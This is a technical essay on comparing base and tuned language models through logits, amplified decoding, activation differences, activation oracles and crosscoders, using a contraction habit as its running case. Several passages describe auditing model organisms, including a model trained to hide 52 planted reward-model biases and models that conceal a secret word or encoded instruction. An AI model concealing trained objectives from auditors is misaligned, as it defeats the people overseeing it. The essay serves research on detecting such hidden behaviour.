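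*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* comes closest to a stage-by-stage study of style. It compares Olmo 3 7B's and Tülu 3 8B's answers to 263 prompts after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, measuring how far apart they are on 25 features. The answers grew closer in meaning, with the distance falling from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. The models came to differ more in whether they used headings and stock openings such as "Great question", but their use of lists became more alike. Differences in vocabulary variety grew during DPO and then shrank.

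The paper concludes that each model's conventions emerge during SFT and that later stages reshape them. The claim about later stages is better supported, because the claim about SFT depends on the base model, which the paper itself calls a mere reference. Most of the measurements are distances between two models, so they would not show a change common to both. For example, if DPO halved contraction use in both models, the distance could stay small throughout.

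The training stage with the largest effect can differ between model sizes, so results from one size may not carry over to another. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures the branching factor, roughly the number of continuations that are plausible under the model at each step, in OLMo 2 models. In the 7B model, SFT lowered it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13B model, DPO had the larger effect, lowering it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for SFT.

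Even a clear jump at one checkpoint shows only the stage at which a behavior changed, not what caused the change. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 7B's failures on a recall task fell from 194 out of 400 to 58 out of 400 at SFT and barely changed afterwards, but notes that such comparisons do not isolate the effect of a training objective. The data, the number of steps and the learning rate change along with the objective.

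### A contraction count for Olmo 3

None of these stage-by-stage studies counts contractions. The published checkpoints make the experiment fairly cheap, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* has already run 13 of them from Olmo 3 7B. The comparisons that matter most are these:

| Comparison | What the developers changed |
|---|---|
| Base → Think-SFT | Fine-tuning on about 2.3 million reasoning answers from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 |
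| Think-SFT → Instruct-SFT | Fine-tuning on chat answers, many from GPT-4.1 |
| Instruct-SFT → Instruct-DPO | About 260,000 preference pairs |
| Instruct-DPO → Instruct | Reinforcement learning |
| Base → RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning alone, with no fine-tuning before it |

The base model and the tuned checkpoints would first continue the same informal passages, without a chat template or added instructions. The tuned checkpoints would then answer ordinary questions in the chat template, without a system prompt. Because the Think model reasons before it answers, the investigator would either count only the final answer or suppress the reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning section, as the diversity study did. In both tasks, the investigator would measure the share of possible contractions that the model uses.

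The samples would have to be much larger than Freeburg's. The finished Olmo 3 7B wrote about 4,900 contractions per million words in Rudnicka and Juzek's essays. At that rate, 10,000 words contain about 49 contractions, with a random error of about 14% even if they occur independently. In 200,000 words there are about 980, and the error falls to about 3%. Since contractions cluster within answers, the investigator should estimate the real error by resampling whole prompts. All checkpoints should also run on the same software version, to avoid a shift like the one in the Mistral-7B reruns.

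Because Olmo 3's training data is public, the investigator can also count contractions in the fine-tuning answers and the preference pairs, then predict at which stages the model should use them more or less often. *Chunky Post-Training* similarly suggests checking which features the preference data favours, to explain how Tülu 3's quirks changed after SFT. Contractions would be an easy first case because a script can count them in every pair.

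A match between data and output would still be only a correlation. To test whether the data caused the output, someone would have to repeat one training stage with a single edit, such as expanding every "don't" in the fine-tuning answers to "do not", and compare the new checkpoint with one from an unedited run. Anyone with enough computing power can do this with Olmo 3 because its data and training code are public.

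## Comparing the scores a model gives to each next word

Counting contractions in generated text uses only the one token drawn at each step. The logits cover the whole vocabulary, so they also reveal shifts in words the model rarely writes. Suppose that tuning lowers the chance of "don't" from 0.5% to 0.05% in places where a model could use it. Over 1,000 such places, the base model would write "don't" about five times and the tuned model once or not at all, which is too few for a firm conclusion. The logits would show the tenfold fall at each of those places.

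Loops and refusals can't distort the result either, because both models read the same human-written passages and neither has to write anything.

### The odds of a contraction

To test for a contraction habit, the investigator collects human texts that contain "don't" or "do not", cuts each text just before that phrase and gives the same opening to both models. The next token is then often either " don" or " do" (the space is part of the token). For each model, the investigator reads the probabilities of these two tokens and rescales them to add up to 100%.

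In an invented example, the base model gives the contracted option 40% of the two and the tuned model gives it 5%. The change in the log-odds is

Δ = ln(0.05/0.95) − ln(0.40/0.60) ≈ −2.94 + 0.41 ≈ −2.5

which means that the odds of a contraction have fallen to about a thirteenth of what they were. Since the sum in the softmax formula cancels out, the same figure comes straight from the logits z:

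Δ = [z_tuned(don) − z_tuned(do)] − [z_base(don) − z_base(do)]

The subtraction inside each bracket is necessary because logits have no fixed zero point. Adding 3 to every logit of a model leaves all its probabilities unchanged, so a higher logit for " don" in one model does not by itself mean that the model gives " don" a higher probability.

A single place is weak evidence, so the investigator averages Δ over several hundred places from different texts and uses the variation between texts to estimate the margin of error. A fall from 1% to 0.1% counts about as much in this average as a fall from 40% to 6%, although readers would notice only the second, so the average change in probability is also worth reporting.

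Scoring one more token distinguishes "do not" from phrases like "I do like". The investigator compares P(do) × P(not | do), the probability of "do not", with P(don) × P('t | don), the probability of "don't". The investigator should also give the tuned model the passages inside its chat template, as the opening of an assistant's answer.

### Searching the whole vocabulary

This test works only for a habit that the investigator already suspects. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) instead searches the whole vocabulary for tokens that tuning has made more likely.

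Both models read the first T tokens of N texts from a general collection of web pages. At every position, the method subtracts the base model's logit from the tuned model's for each token v in the vocabulary:

Δ_v(x) = z_tuned,v(x) − z_base,v(x)

Here x is the text up to that position. At each position, the method keeps the K tokens with the largest increases. It then counts how many positions each token was kept at and returns the K tokens with the highest counts. Kocher and colleagues recommend N = 1,000 texts, T = 30 positions per text and K = 100, which means keeping 100 tokens at each of 30,000 positions, from a vocabulary that often has more than 100,000. They found that a few hundred texts, or about ten positions per text, were already enough. Taking the mean or median of the differences would be simpler, but it gave noisy results or none.

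The tests mainly used model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a known unusual property. One of these is a version of Qwen3 1.7B tuned on documents with false advice about baking cakes. The logit for "cake" rose at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions, by 2.94 on average, even though the texts were random web pages. The logit for "Applied", which is less closely connected to the documents, rose at 20,179 positions and by only 0.67 on average.

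A single list can mix the effects of several tuning choices. To separate them, the researchers arrange the differences in a matrix M with one row per position and one column per token, keep only the K largest increases in each row and set everything else to zero. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates M as the product of two much smaller matrices, W and H, whose entries can't be negative:

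M ≈ W H

Each row of H is a topic, which is a list of tokens with weights. Each row of W gives the strength of every topic at one position. Tokens whose scores tend to rise together end up in the same topic.

The researchers applied this to a model tuned on the cake documents and on documents containing false claims about comments in computer code, and set it to find five topics. One topic collected baking words in English and Chinese, and another collected mostly programming words. A third consisted almost entirely of capitalised fragments, such as "ATERIAL" and "ENTION", which came from headings in the training documents. Of the last two, one grouped word endings and the other grouped words with the same capitalisation and leading space. Nobody set out to teach the model the capitalised headings, so the method can evidently detect formatting that a model learned unintentionally.

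### Detection when the tuning data is diluted

Models tuned on a single subject are unusually easy to inspect. Ordinary post-training covers thousands of subjects, and adding general web text to the cake documents brings the tuning data closer to that. Kocher and colleagues added increasing amounts, up to twice as much web text as cake text, and compared their method with the Activation Difference Lens, which averages the differences between two models' internal activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, the 2025 paper that introduced the lens, had already reported that such mixing mostly removes the trace the lens detects.

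GPT-5 mini estimated what share of each method's tokens related to cake baking. A GPT-5 agent also received the tokens, questioned both models and guessed what the tuning had been about, and GPT-5 mini graded the guess from 1 to 5. Diff Mining produced more relevant tokens and better guesses at every level of dilution. Three of its four developers had also worked on the activation method, so they had little reason to put that method at a disadvantage. But the comparison used only one small model and one planted subject, and adding twice as much web text is still mild dilution compared with the data mixture for a normal chat model.

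### The auditing game with 52 planted biases

A harder test comes from an auditing game that Marks and colleagues organised in 2025, in which teams of researchers tried to discover what was wrong with a model. The organisers had trained it to believe 52 false claims about biases in reward models, the models that score answers during reinforcement learning. The claims included, for example, that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to JavaScript with semicolons. The organisers then trained the model to hide the biases. Not every team solved the game, even after tens of hours of work.

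Kocher and colleagues ran Diff Mining on a public replication of the game that uses Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The table shows some of the tokens from a single pass over web text.

| Token | Positions where it was among the 100 largest increases | Planted claim about what reward models prefer |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 60.6% | (the theme of all 52) |
| Kotlin | 14.9% | Kotlin code without nullable types |
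| chocolate | 12.5% | Chocolate in every recipe |
| atomic | 11.5% | The atomic number after each chemical element |
| decimal | 10.8% | At least one decimal place in every number |
| JavaScript | 7.8% | JavaScript without semicolons |

The researchers report tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. Their main table, which they describe as a selection, covers 13 of them. The choice of texts affects which tokens appear. Multilingual text produced colour words, which match a bias about answers in Spanish, and a collection of school maths problems produced "odds", which matches a bias about how to write probabilities.

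This list would give an auditor a much better starting point, but the tokens mostly name subjects, and the researchers matched them to biases they already knew. "JavaScript" would lead an auditor to the right programming language without revealing that the semicolons are missing. "Decimal" suggests a formatting habit, but the word could have risen in the list because the model learned to talk about decimals, whether or not it writes that August has "31.0 days". Single digits also rank high, which would fit a model that adds figures everywhere. The judge in the cake experiments had instructions to treat ordinary number tokens as irrelevant.

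### Stylistic habits in the token lists

In the paper's appendix, Kocher and colleagues compared a Llama 70B model with a version trained on reasoning texts from DeepSeek R1. The top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps" and "Alright". These words carry almost no subject matter, but they are part of R1's reasoning style, which Llama acquired through training on R1's texts.

Another model had learned to play a guessing game about the word "smile" without ever writing it. The list for this model contains expected words such as "photographers", "selfies" and "emojis", but about half of the top 20 tokens are em dashes attached to another word. For example, "—you" was among the largest increases at 55.1% of positions, and "—it" at 52.4%. The paper discusses only the words related to smiling, not the dashes, which may come from the style of the game dialogues used for tuning. Freeburg's comparison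 of the base and tuned Llama 3.1 8B relied on four em dashes in generated text. Comparing the two models' logits would measure the change at thousands of positions.

Diff Mining also detects a persona. In a model trained to love mathematics, the list consists largely of mathematical terms in several languages, with "symmetry" at 38.7% of positions and "elegant" at 16.5%. The model talks openly about this passion in conversation, so a few questions would also have revealed it.

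### Why the method could miss a missing "don't"

A contraction habit differs from these cases because it involves some of the most common words in English. Kocher and colleagues remove common stopwords, which are frequent words with little content, from each list before the judge sees it. The paper does not print the stopwords, but typical lists include tokens used in contractions. The English list in NLTK, a popular Python library for text analysis, has "do", "not", "don" and "t". The judge's instructions also give "'s" as an example of a token to mark as irrelevant.

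This filter makes sense for finding out whether a model was tuned on cake recipes. But because of it, the published scores don't measure how well the method detects a grammatical habit, since a perfect list of contraction tokens would score close to zero. The ranking itself keeps common words, and the raw list from the auditing game includes " for", " in" and " and", so an investigator interested in style should read the unfiltered list.

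Even there, a contraction habit may not appear, because the method ranks only increases. In the invented example, the contracted form fell from 40% to 5% and the full form rose from 60% to 95%. If the two share all the probability at that place, their log-probabilities change by

" don": ln(0.05/0.40) ≈ −2.08

" do": ln(0.95/0.60) ≈ +0.46

The method ignores the large fall in the avoided form's score, and the small rise in its replacement's score may well not be among the 100 largest increases. The method can therefore detect an avoided form only through its replacement, whose score has little room to rise if the replacement was already common.

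Pornographic words in the diluted models illustrate the same limitation. Adding web text to the tuning data often put such words among the boosted tokens. Kocher and colleagues suggest that earlier post-training may have suppressed these words and that the web text brought some of them back. If so, the suppression became visible only because later training partly reversed it.

Places where a model could use a contraction are also rare. If one position in 100 offers a choice between "don't" and "do not", a boost for " do" limited to those positions can put the token on the list at no more than 1% of positions. The 52nd token in the auditing-game list reached 7.0%, so " do" would rank far below it.

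To rank the tokens that tuning has suppressed, the investigator can subtract in the opposite order, base minus tuned. An earlier abstract of *Diff Mining*, on the ICLR conference website, mentions tokens "amplified or suppressed", but the full paper's formulas rank only the amplified ones. Because contractions are rare, the investigator can also replace the random web pages with passages cut just before a possible contraction, much as the researchers used Spanish text to bring out a bias about Spanish.

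Kocher and colleagues also tried a looser count of how often a token's logit rises by any amount. On the auditing-game model, this count produced "Liter", which they connect to a planted preference for writing out units instead of abbreviating them. Of the 52 biases, that preference is probably the closest to writing "do not" for "don't". As with the other tokens, though, "Liter" may reflect what the model learned about units more than how it writes them.

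### Amplifying the difference

An alternative to ranking tokens is to exaggerate what tuning changed and let the model write. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, call their version Contrastive Decoding Diffing. At each step, the program combines the log-probabilities of both models into a new score:

score(v) = (1 + β) log p_tuned(v) − β log p_base(v)

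Setting β = 0 leaves the tuned model unchanged, and a larger β pushes the text further away from the base model. A cutoff excludes any token less than a tenth as likely as the tuned model's most likely token, because otherwise the formula can give high scores to nonsensical tokens.

The effect on contractions follows from the same formula, since the log-odds combine in the same way. In a weaker hypothetical habit, tuning lowers the probability of the contracted option from 40% to 30%. Ignoring the cutoff, β = 1 lowers the 30% to about 22%, and β = 5 lowers it to less than 5%. Amplification can thus make a change that a reader would overlook hard to miss. However, the amplified rate depends on the chosen β, so it shows only the direction of the original change, not its size.

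Earlier work used the same arithmetic under other names. In 2025, Aranguri and McGrath of the company Goodfire used it to find rare harmful behaviour and called the method logit diff amplification. According to Brzozowski and colleagues, Aranguri and McGrath gave the models ordinary user messages and measured how often harmful answers appeared with and without amplification. Kocher and colleagues object that the strength needs tuning for each model. If a relevant token starts out very unlikely, amplifying it enough to appear in the text may also make the text incoherent. Their method avoids this problem because it doesn't generate text.

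Brzozowski and colleagues aim to recover specific facts from the tuning data. They leave out the chat template and start the text with nothing or with a single word such as "The" or "In", so that the opening doesn't suggest a subject. A language model then uses 50 such texts to write a description of the tuning data, and a grader scores the description from 1 to 5. A score of 4 requires at least two specific facts, such as a name or a number.

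They tested five sets of planted false facts in each of four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The method's average score was at least 4 in 16 of the 20 cases. When a model had been tuned on a false account of a drug approval, the method recovered the drug's name, the 12–0 committee vote and the claimed 37% reduction in decline. The Activation Difference Lens averaged 2.42 on the same scale, which usually means it identified the subject and little else. The paper reports that the method beat the lens in 19 cases, but its table shows a tie in one of them. The scale favours methods that write full sentences, since a list of related words rarely includes details such as a vote count.

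How much amplification contributes depends on the model. Gemma 3 1B scored 4.31 with it and 3.71 without it, so most of that model's success came from the missing template and the vague openings. Qwen3 32B scored 3.49 with amplification and only 1.82 without it.

The texts also contained traces of the Claude models that had generated the training documents. A fictional expert named Dr. Elena Rodriguez appeared in the output for all five subjects, from cake baking to Roman concrete. She was not one of the planted facts, but the Claude models had kept reusing her name. Stock adjectives such as "groundbreaking" also appeared across all five subjects. If a developer takes an assistant's example answers from another model, as the Olmo 3 team did with GPT-4.1, the assistant could carry similar traces of that model.

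The frequency of such a mark in amplified text is a poor guide to its frequency in the training data. Dr. Rodriguez was in 56.0% of the training documents and 48.0% of the outputs for the drug approval, but in 0.5% of the documents and 49% of the outputs for cake baking. Brzozowski and colleagues suspect that different versions of the generator account for this mismatch but could not verify it. Likewise, a high rate of "do not" in amplified text would not show how common the phrase was in the tuning data.

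The researchers also tuned Llama 3.2 1B on four existing collections of reasoning problems, separately and mixed. The method identified the problems' subjects and often the exact layout of questions and answers. It was less reliable at detecting whether the example answers spelled out their reasoning. In three of five comparisons, it could not tell the version trained on such answers from the version trained without them.

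### What access to the weights adds

Diff Mining and Contrastive Decoding Diffing need only a model's output scores, which a company could in principle provide through an API without releasing the weights. Diff Mining's standard ranking would work as well with log-probabilities as with logits, because converting one into the other shifts every token's score at a position by the same amount.

Many APIs return scores for only a few of the most likely tokens, or for none. A list of five may be enough for the contraction test, since " do" and " don" are often both among the most likely options, but it would omit most of the rare words that Diff Mining relies on. Brzozowski and colleagues note that their method does not work with such a list. Both methods also need scores from the earlier model, which a company has little reason to keep online. If the base and tuned weights are both published,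 an outsider can get complete scores from both models, leave out the template and the system prompt, and repeat the test on the same models years later.

The published weights also give investigators access to the activations, but this has not helped them find planted facts so far, since methods that use only output scores did better than the Activation Difference Lens. However, those methods don't show how the model arrives at its scores. A drop of 2.5 in the log-odds of "don't" could come from a change that affects only contractions or from one that makes all of the model's prose more formal. An investigator can check for the wider shift by testing other informal words in the same way, but needs the activations to find out whether a single internal change caused all the changes in score.

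## Comparing average activations inside two models

An investigator can compare activations in a base model and its tuned version to find out whether a single internal change made both "don't" and other informal words rarer. The two models usually have the same layers and produce vectors of the same length, so the investigator can run both on the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other.

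This subtraction is the basis of the Activation Difference Lens, which the Diff Mining experiments used for comparison. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) reported in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that the lens identifies the subject of narrow tuning very well but finds little or nothing after ordinary chat tuning.

### From 10,000 texts to a few words

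Both models read the first five tokens of 10,000 general texts that have nothing to do with the tuning. For text x and token position j, the method subtracts the activations in the middle layer and then averages over all N texts:

δ_j(x) = h_tuned,j(x) − h_base,j(x)

δ̄_j = (1/N) Σ_x δ_j(x)

Differences that depend on a particular text mostly cancel out in the average, leaving a shift that occurs in the tuned model regardless of the text. Each of the five positions has its own average. Minder and colleagues also tried positions up to the 128th and found that later ones generally contained less information, although the best position varied between models.

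An average difference is a long list of numbers, so it has to be translated into words. The main tool for this is Patchscope, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues published in 2024. The tuned model reads a short prompt that repeats each word after an arrow:

man → man
1135 → 1135
hello → hello
?

The program replaces the model's middle-layer activation at the question mark with the average difference, multiplied by a factor λ. The pattern in the prompt leads the model to repeat a token, so its probabilities for the next token show which words the inserted vector most resembles. The example words can also appear in the result, so the researchers use three versions of the prompt with different examples and keep only tokens that rank high in all three. They try 30 values of λ, and GPT-5 mini chooses the one that gives the most coherent set of words. This probably favours subject matter, since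 a list like "not", "do" and "is" would not look coherent.

A simpler tool, the logit lens, applies the model's last step, which turns activations into logits, directly to the difference, but it gave weaker results. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the logit lens assumes a middle layer represents words the same way as the last layer. The paper adds a variant that first estimates how a shift in the middle layer would change the final activation.

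The researchers also steer the tuned model by adding a multiple of the average difference to its activations at every token while it answers 20 ordinary chat prompts. They search for the largest multiple that keeps the answers coherent.

In one example, training on 40,000 synthetic documents had taught Gemma 3 1B false baking tips, such as setting the oven to 450°F and using butter straight from the freezer. Although the texts used for the comparison were not about baking, Patchscope gave "Culinary" a probability of 52%, a Korean word for "you" 40% and "masterful" 3%. When the researchers asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer began "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method".

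### The test on 33 models

Minder and colleagues tested the lens on 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave harmful advice on medicine, extreme sports or finance, and six played a game in which the user guesses a secret word. The last had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers.

A GPT-5 agent received the words from Patchscope and the logit lens, along with steered and unsteered answers to the 20 prompts. It could question both models before describing what the tuning was about. Other agents received only the unsteered answers but could ask more questions. GPT-5 mini graded each description from 1 to 5.

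| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Lens results, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Lens results, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 is a low bar. For a false fact, the agent only has to name the rough topic, and the grading instructions accept "business strategy" for documents about why productivity rose at Mercedes. The cake description earned a 3, which requires the exact topic and at least a vague version of one planted claim. So the 91% mostly measures how often the agent found the subject. (The 1% presumably counts individual runs, since a single model out of 33 would already be 3%.)

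Language models did the grading at nearly every step, which adds noise. The researchers repeated the word ratings with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The graders' counts of relevant words differed, but in every count the activation differences produced far more relevant words than either model's ordinary activations did.

The main test compared each organism with the chat model the researchers had made it from. For ten false-fact organisms, they also ran the comparison against the original base model, so the difference included all of the developer's post-training as well as the planted facts. The agents did about as well with the base model as with the chat model. The lens can therefore help an outsider who has only the base weights and a specialised final model, but it will mainly show the last, narrow round of tuning.

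### The overfitting explanation

Minder and colleagues think the traces are so clear because the models overfit. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents better by always representing cakes, and nothing in the data trains it not to do the same with other texts.

To test this, they removed only the part of the shift that lies along the average difference δ̄:

P = δ̄ δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

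h_new = P h_base + (I − P) h_tuned

P keeps the part of an activation along δ̄, and I − P keeps the rest. The tuned model therefore runs with the base model's value in that direction and its own values in all the others. If the shift is overfitting, undoing it should make the model worse at predicting the tuning documents and better at predicting general text.

All three models tested got worse at predicting the tuning documents. On general text, the Qwen and Llama models improved, but Gemma 3 1B got slightly worse. The researchers think the tuned Gemma has moved so far from its base version that replacing its activations in almost any direction disrupts it. Control directions raised Gemma's error by a similar amount, which supports this explanation. The test shows that all three models use the shift to predict the tuning documents, but there is clear evidence that the shift harms prediction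 on general text only for the Qwen and Llama models.

### Mixed data and chat tuning

If overfitting to a single subject causes the trace, adding other subjects should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 false-fact documents and added up to 80,000 web texts. As few as 4,000 weakened the trace substantially. With equal numbers of false-fact documents and web texts, no agent averaged above 2 in any setting. Llama 3.2 1B lost its trace with only 4,000 web texts, but it also learned the false facts less well, so weaker learning may explain part of the loss.

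Mixing in chat data has been less effective. When the researchers added unrelated conversations to the harmful-advice data, the trace shrank, but agents using the lens still scored higher than the chat-only agent with 50 questions. *How to train your model organism* (2026) likewise finds that adding chat data only partly removes such traces. In its cake model, the mixture even made the activations look less natural, possibly because the lens is applied to web texts. A model trained on cakes and web texts learns not to represent cakes when it processes a web page, but chat data may not teach it that. The weakness is also partly specific to the lens, since Kocher and colleagues got more relevant tokens from logits at every level of dilution.

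Ordinary chat tuning covers far more subjects than any of these mixtures. Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B and found no clear trace in the words or the steered answers, except at one position in Qwen. There, Patchscope produced seven Chinese connecting phrases, such as "under the circumstances" and "on this basis". These could reflect a style of writing, but without Qwen's training data the researchers could not tell whether they mattered.

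The test was also poorly suited to detecting changes in style. The grader judged relevance using only a generic description of chat tuning, and its list of frequent tokens left out common English words. The researchers evaluated the steered answers by how similar their overall meaning was to that of typical chat data. A change from "don't" to "do not" would barely affect either measure. The result shows that chat tuning leaves no obvious topic in the average difference, but it does not rule out a stylistic shift.

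Tuning for a broad specialty falls in between. The researchers examined three versions of Qwen2.5 VL 3B, a model that also reads images. Another team had tuned these versions on biomedical, food or satellite pictures. Patchscope produced almost no relevant words, and steering made the answers only slightly more like the tuning data. The agent that had lens results but could not ask the models any questions still did better than the chat-only agent that could ask 50, although neither could send the models an image.

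Among open-weight releases, the lens is therefore most promising for public chat models that someone has tuned further on one subject. A general assistant like Olmo 3 Instruct is much closer to the cases where the lens showed nothing, so a null result on such a model is very weak evidence about whether the developer made deliberate choices about style.

Even a clear difference may be partly due to chance in one training run. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) notes that anyone comparing one base model with one tuned model assumes that a second run of the same recipe would end up close to the first. Outsiders usually can't check this for a commercial release, because the developer publishes the model from only one run.

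### Why an average can hide a contraction habit

A contraction habit has a further disadvantage, which simple arithmetic can illustrate. The numbers here are invented and do not come from any experiment. Suppose tuning shifts the activation by 10 units in some direction, but only at the 2% of positions where the model could write a contraction. The average shift is

0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.2

Suppose the tuning also makes the model represent "I am a helpful assistant" at every position, as a shift of 3 units in an unrelated direction. The contraction shift is more than three times as large as the assistant shift where a contraction is possible, but only a fifteenth as large when averaged over all positions.

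The average difference would point almost entirely in the assistant direction, so the resulting words would describe an assistant. A small vector is not a problem in itself, because Patchscope rescales it. Using more texts would reduce random noise but leave the ratio of 0.2 to 3 unchanged. The true share may also be well below 2%, because few texts have a place where "don't" could appear in their first five tokens.

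The investigator can solve much of this problem by taking the difference just before each possible contraction, as in the logit test. The contraction shift keeps its full size of 10 at those positions. The assistant shift is the same everywhere, so subtracting the average difference at ordinary positions removes it.

The investigator can use the resulting vector to test whether one change affected several informal words. With the formula that Minder and colleagues used to test for overfitting, the investigator can restore the base model's value in this direction and then score the next word again. If only "don't" regains its old odds, the change is probably specific to contractions. If "kids" and "okay" recover as well, a single internal change made the model's prose more formal in general. A partial recovery would be hard to interpret because some of the effect could still come from other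 layers.

### Activation oracles

The lens produces lists of words and odd pieces of text that someone still has to interpret. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, instead trained language models to answer questions about activations in plain English. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study with extra training for this task. Its prompt contains a question, such as whether a text is positive, and some placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, the program adds the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

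h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The formula rescales v to the length of h, so an oracle given a single difference vector can use its direction but not its size. It could not distinguish a slight shift towards formal prose from a strong one.

The training set has about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, the oracle predicts the text just before or after the activations it receives. Another 336,000 are yes/no questions, for example about sentiment or verb tense. The remaining 64,000 are about system prompts and include questions on the assistant's tone, so they come closest to covering a stylistic habit. All the activations came from the original models, and the researchers then applied the oracles, without further training, to tuned versions.

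The hardest test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B that had learned the secret-word game, each with a different word. The oracle named the word in 21% of attempts, versus 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. In another test, Llama 3.3 70B followed an encoded instruction that it had learned not to reveal. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, versus 52% for the best earlier method of that kind.

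General chat made up 90% of the tuning data for the secret-word models, so mixing in other data does not always hide what a model has learned. But these activations came from prompting the models to reveal the secret word, a much more direct approach than averaging activations over unrelated web pages.

Karvonen and colleagues also gave the oracle the differences between two models' activations, using six models tuned on equal parts of harmful advice and chat. An agent with the oracle's answers averaged 2 out of 5, the same as an agent with the Activation Difference Lens. A grade of 2 means the agent found the subject of the advice, such as finance. Higher grades required noticing that something was wrong with the model, and better scores may not have been possible because most of the six behaved normally outside their subject. The oracle needed no adjustment for each new model, while the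 lens needed about 100 trial runs to set the steering strength.

Another experiment tested facts about 100 fictional people, such as their favourite foods. Oracles for the open-weight models gave the right answer about 14% of the time from a prompt containing only a person's name, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 did so 35% of the time. The tuned models themselves answered more than 80% of open-ended questions correctly when asked directly. Asking the model or counting examples in its output is the better method for a property it shows openly, such as a habit of using contractions.

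Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrong and will answer even when they have little evidence, because they were not trained to express uncertainty. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested the published oracles for Qwen3 and found many answers too vague to be proved wrong. When asked for details, the oracles confidently made them up.

The same study describes a problem it calls text inversion. An oracle is trained mostly to predict nearby text, so it can reconstruct the words around an activation and answer from them. If an investigator asks whether a model avoids contractions, the oracle may recover a nearby "do not" and answer yes. The investigator could learn as much by counting contractions in the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes improving the training data and using activations from several layers, and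 the paper's conference abstract reports modest reductions in vague and invented answers.

A comparison with unrelated models can expose some false answers. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used a different technique to describe activation differences in words, and checked how often each model's hidden word appeared in descriptions of the other models. Most rarely did, but "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of Qwen2.5 7B models with a different hidden word. Similarly, if an oracle describes every pair of models as "more formal", that description is not evidence about the pair under study.

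An oracle can also miss something that is present. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies blind spots for particular concepts, and the forum post of the same title reports that an oracle trained from a model with a hidden word very rarely recovers that word. If a release includes only the tuned weights, and neither the base model nor an earlier version is available, an outsider would have to train the oracle from the model that has the habit, and the oracle might then miss it.

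## Learning a shared dictionary of features for two models

An average activation difference combines everything that tuning changed into a single vector, so a change at only a few positions barely affects it. A crosscoder breaks the activations of both models into thousands of components, which lets an investigator compare the models one component at a time. If tuning weakened a component for informal wording, the investigator could in principle detect the change even if that component is active at only one position in a hundred.

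### Sparse features and crosscoders

The method assumes that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, so an activation is roughly the sum of the directions for the concepts present in the text. A model can represent more concepts than there are numbers in its activation vector because only a few concepts matter at any one token. The directions then overlap, and no single number in the vector corresponds to one concept.

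A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to recover these directions. It learns to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature, and its strength is zero on most tokens. Researchers, or a language model they use, name a feature by reading the texts in which it is strongest.

In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic extended this idea to pairs of models with the crosscoder. Both models read the same text x, and the crosscoder computes one list of feature strengths from the two activations:

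f(x) = S( ½ [ E_base h_base(x) + E_tuned h_tuned(x) ] )

The matrices E are learned, and S sets most of the strengths to zero. Each model has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activation from the shared strengths:

ĥ_base(x) = Σ_j f_j(x) d_j,base + b_base

ĥ_tuned(x) = Σ_j f_j(x) d_j,tuned + b_tuned

Feature j therefore has one strength but two directions, and the length of each direction shows how much the feature contributes to that model. The vectors b are constant offsets. The original version minimises

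L = ‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_tuned − ĥ_tuned‖² + λ Σ_j f_j (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,tuned‖)

The squared terms measure the reconstruction errors, and the sum after λ penalises the use of many features at once. After training, the investigator compares the lengths of each feature's two directions:

Δ_j = ½ [ 1 + (‖d_j,tuned‖ − ‖d_j,base‖) / max(‖d_j,tuned‖, ‖d_j,base‖) ]

Δ is 0.5 when a feature contributes equally to both models, 1 when it contributes only to the tuned model, and 0 when it contributes only to the base model. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) count a feature as tuned-only at 0.9 or above, shared between 0.4 and 0.6, and base-only at 0.1 or below. If tuning halved the contribution of a feature for informal wording, its Δ would be 0.25, which is outside all three groups.

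### False tuned-only features

Early crosscoders learned many features with no direction in the base model, and researchers suspected that tuning had introduced the concepts behind them. Minder and colleagues showed that the crosscoder's training loss can produce such features even when the base model also has the concept.

One cause is the penalty on length. In a simplified case, a feature always has a strength of 1, and its true contribution to a model's activation is a. If its direction has length r, that model's part of the loss is (a − r)² + λr. This is smallest at r = a − λ/2, or at r = 0 if a is less than λ/2. With λ = 2, a contribution of 3 in the tuned model gives a length of 2, while a contribution of 0.9 in the base model gives a length of 0, which the researchers call complete shrinkage. The crosscoder's Δ is therefore 1, although the true contributions would give 0.85.

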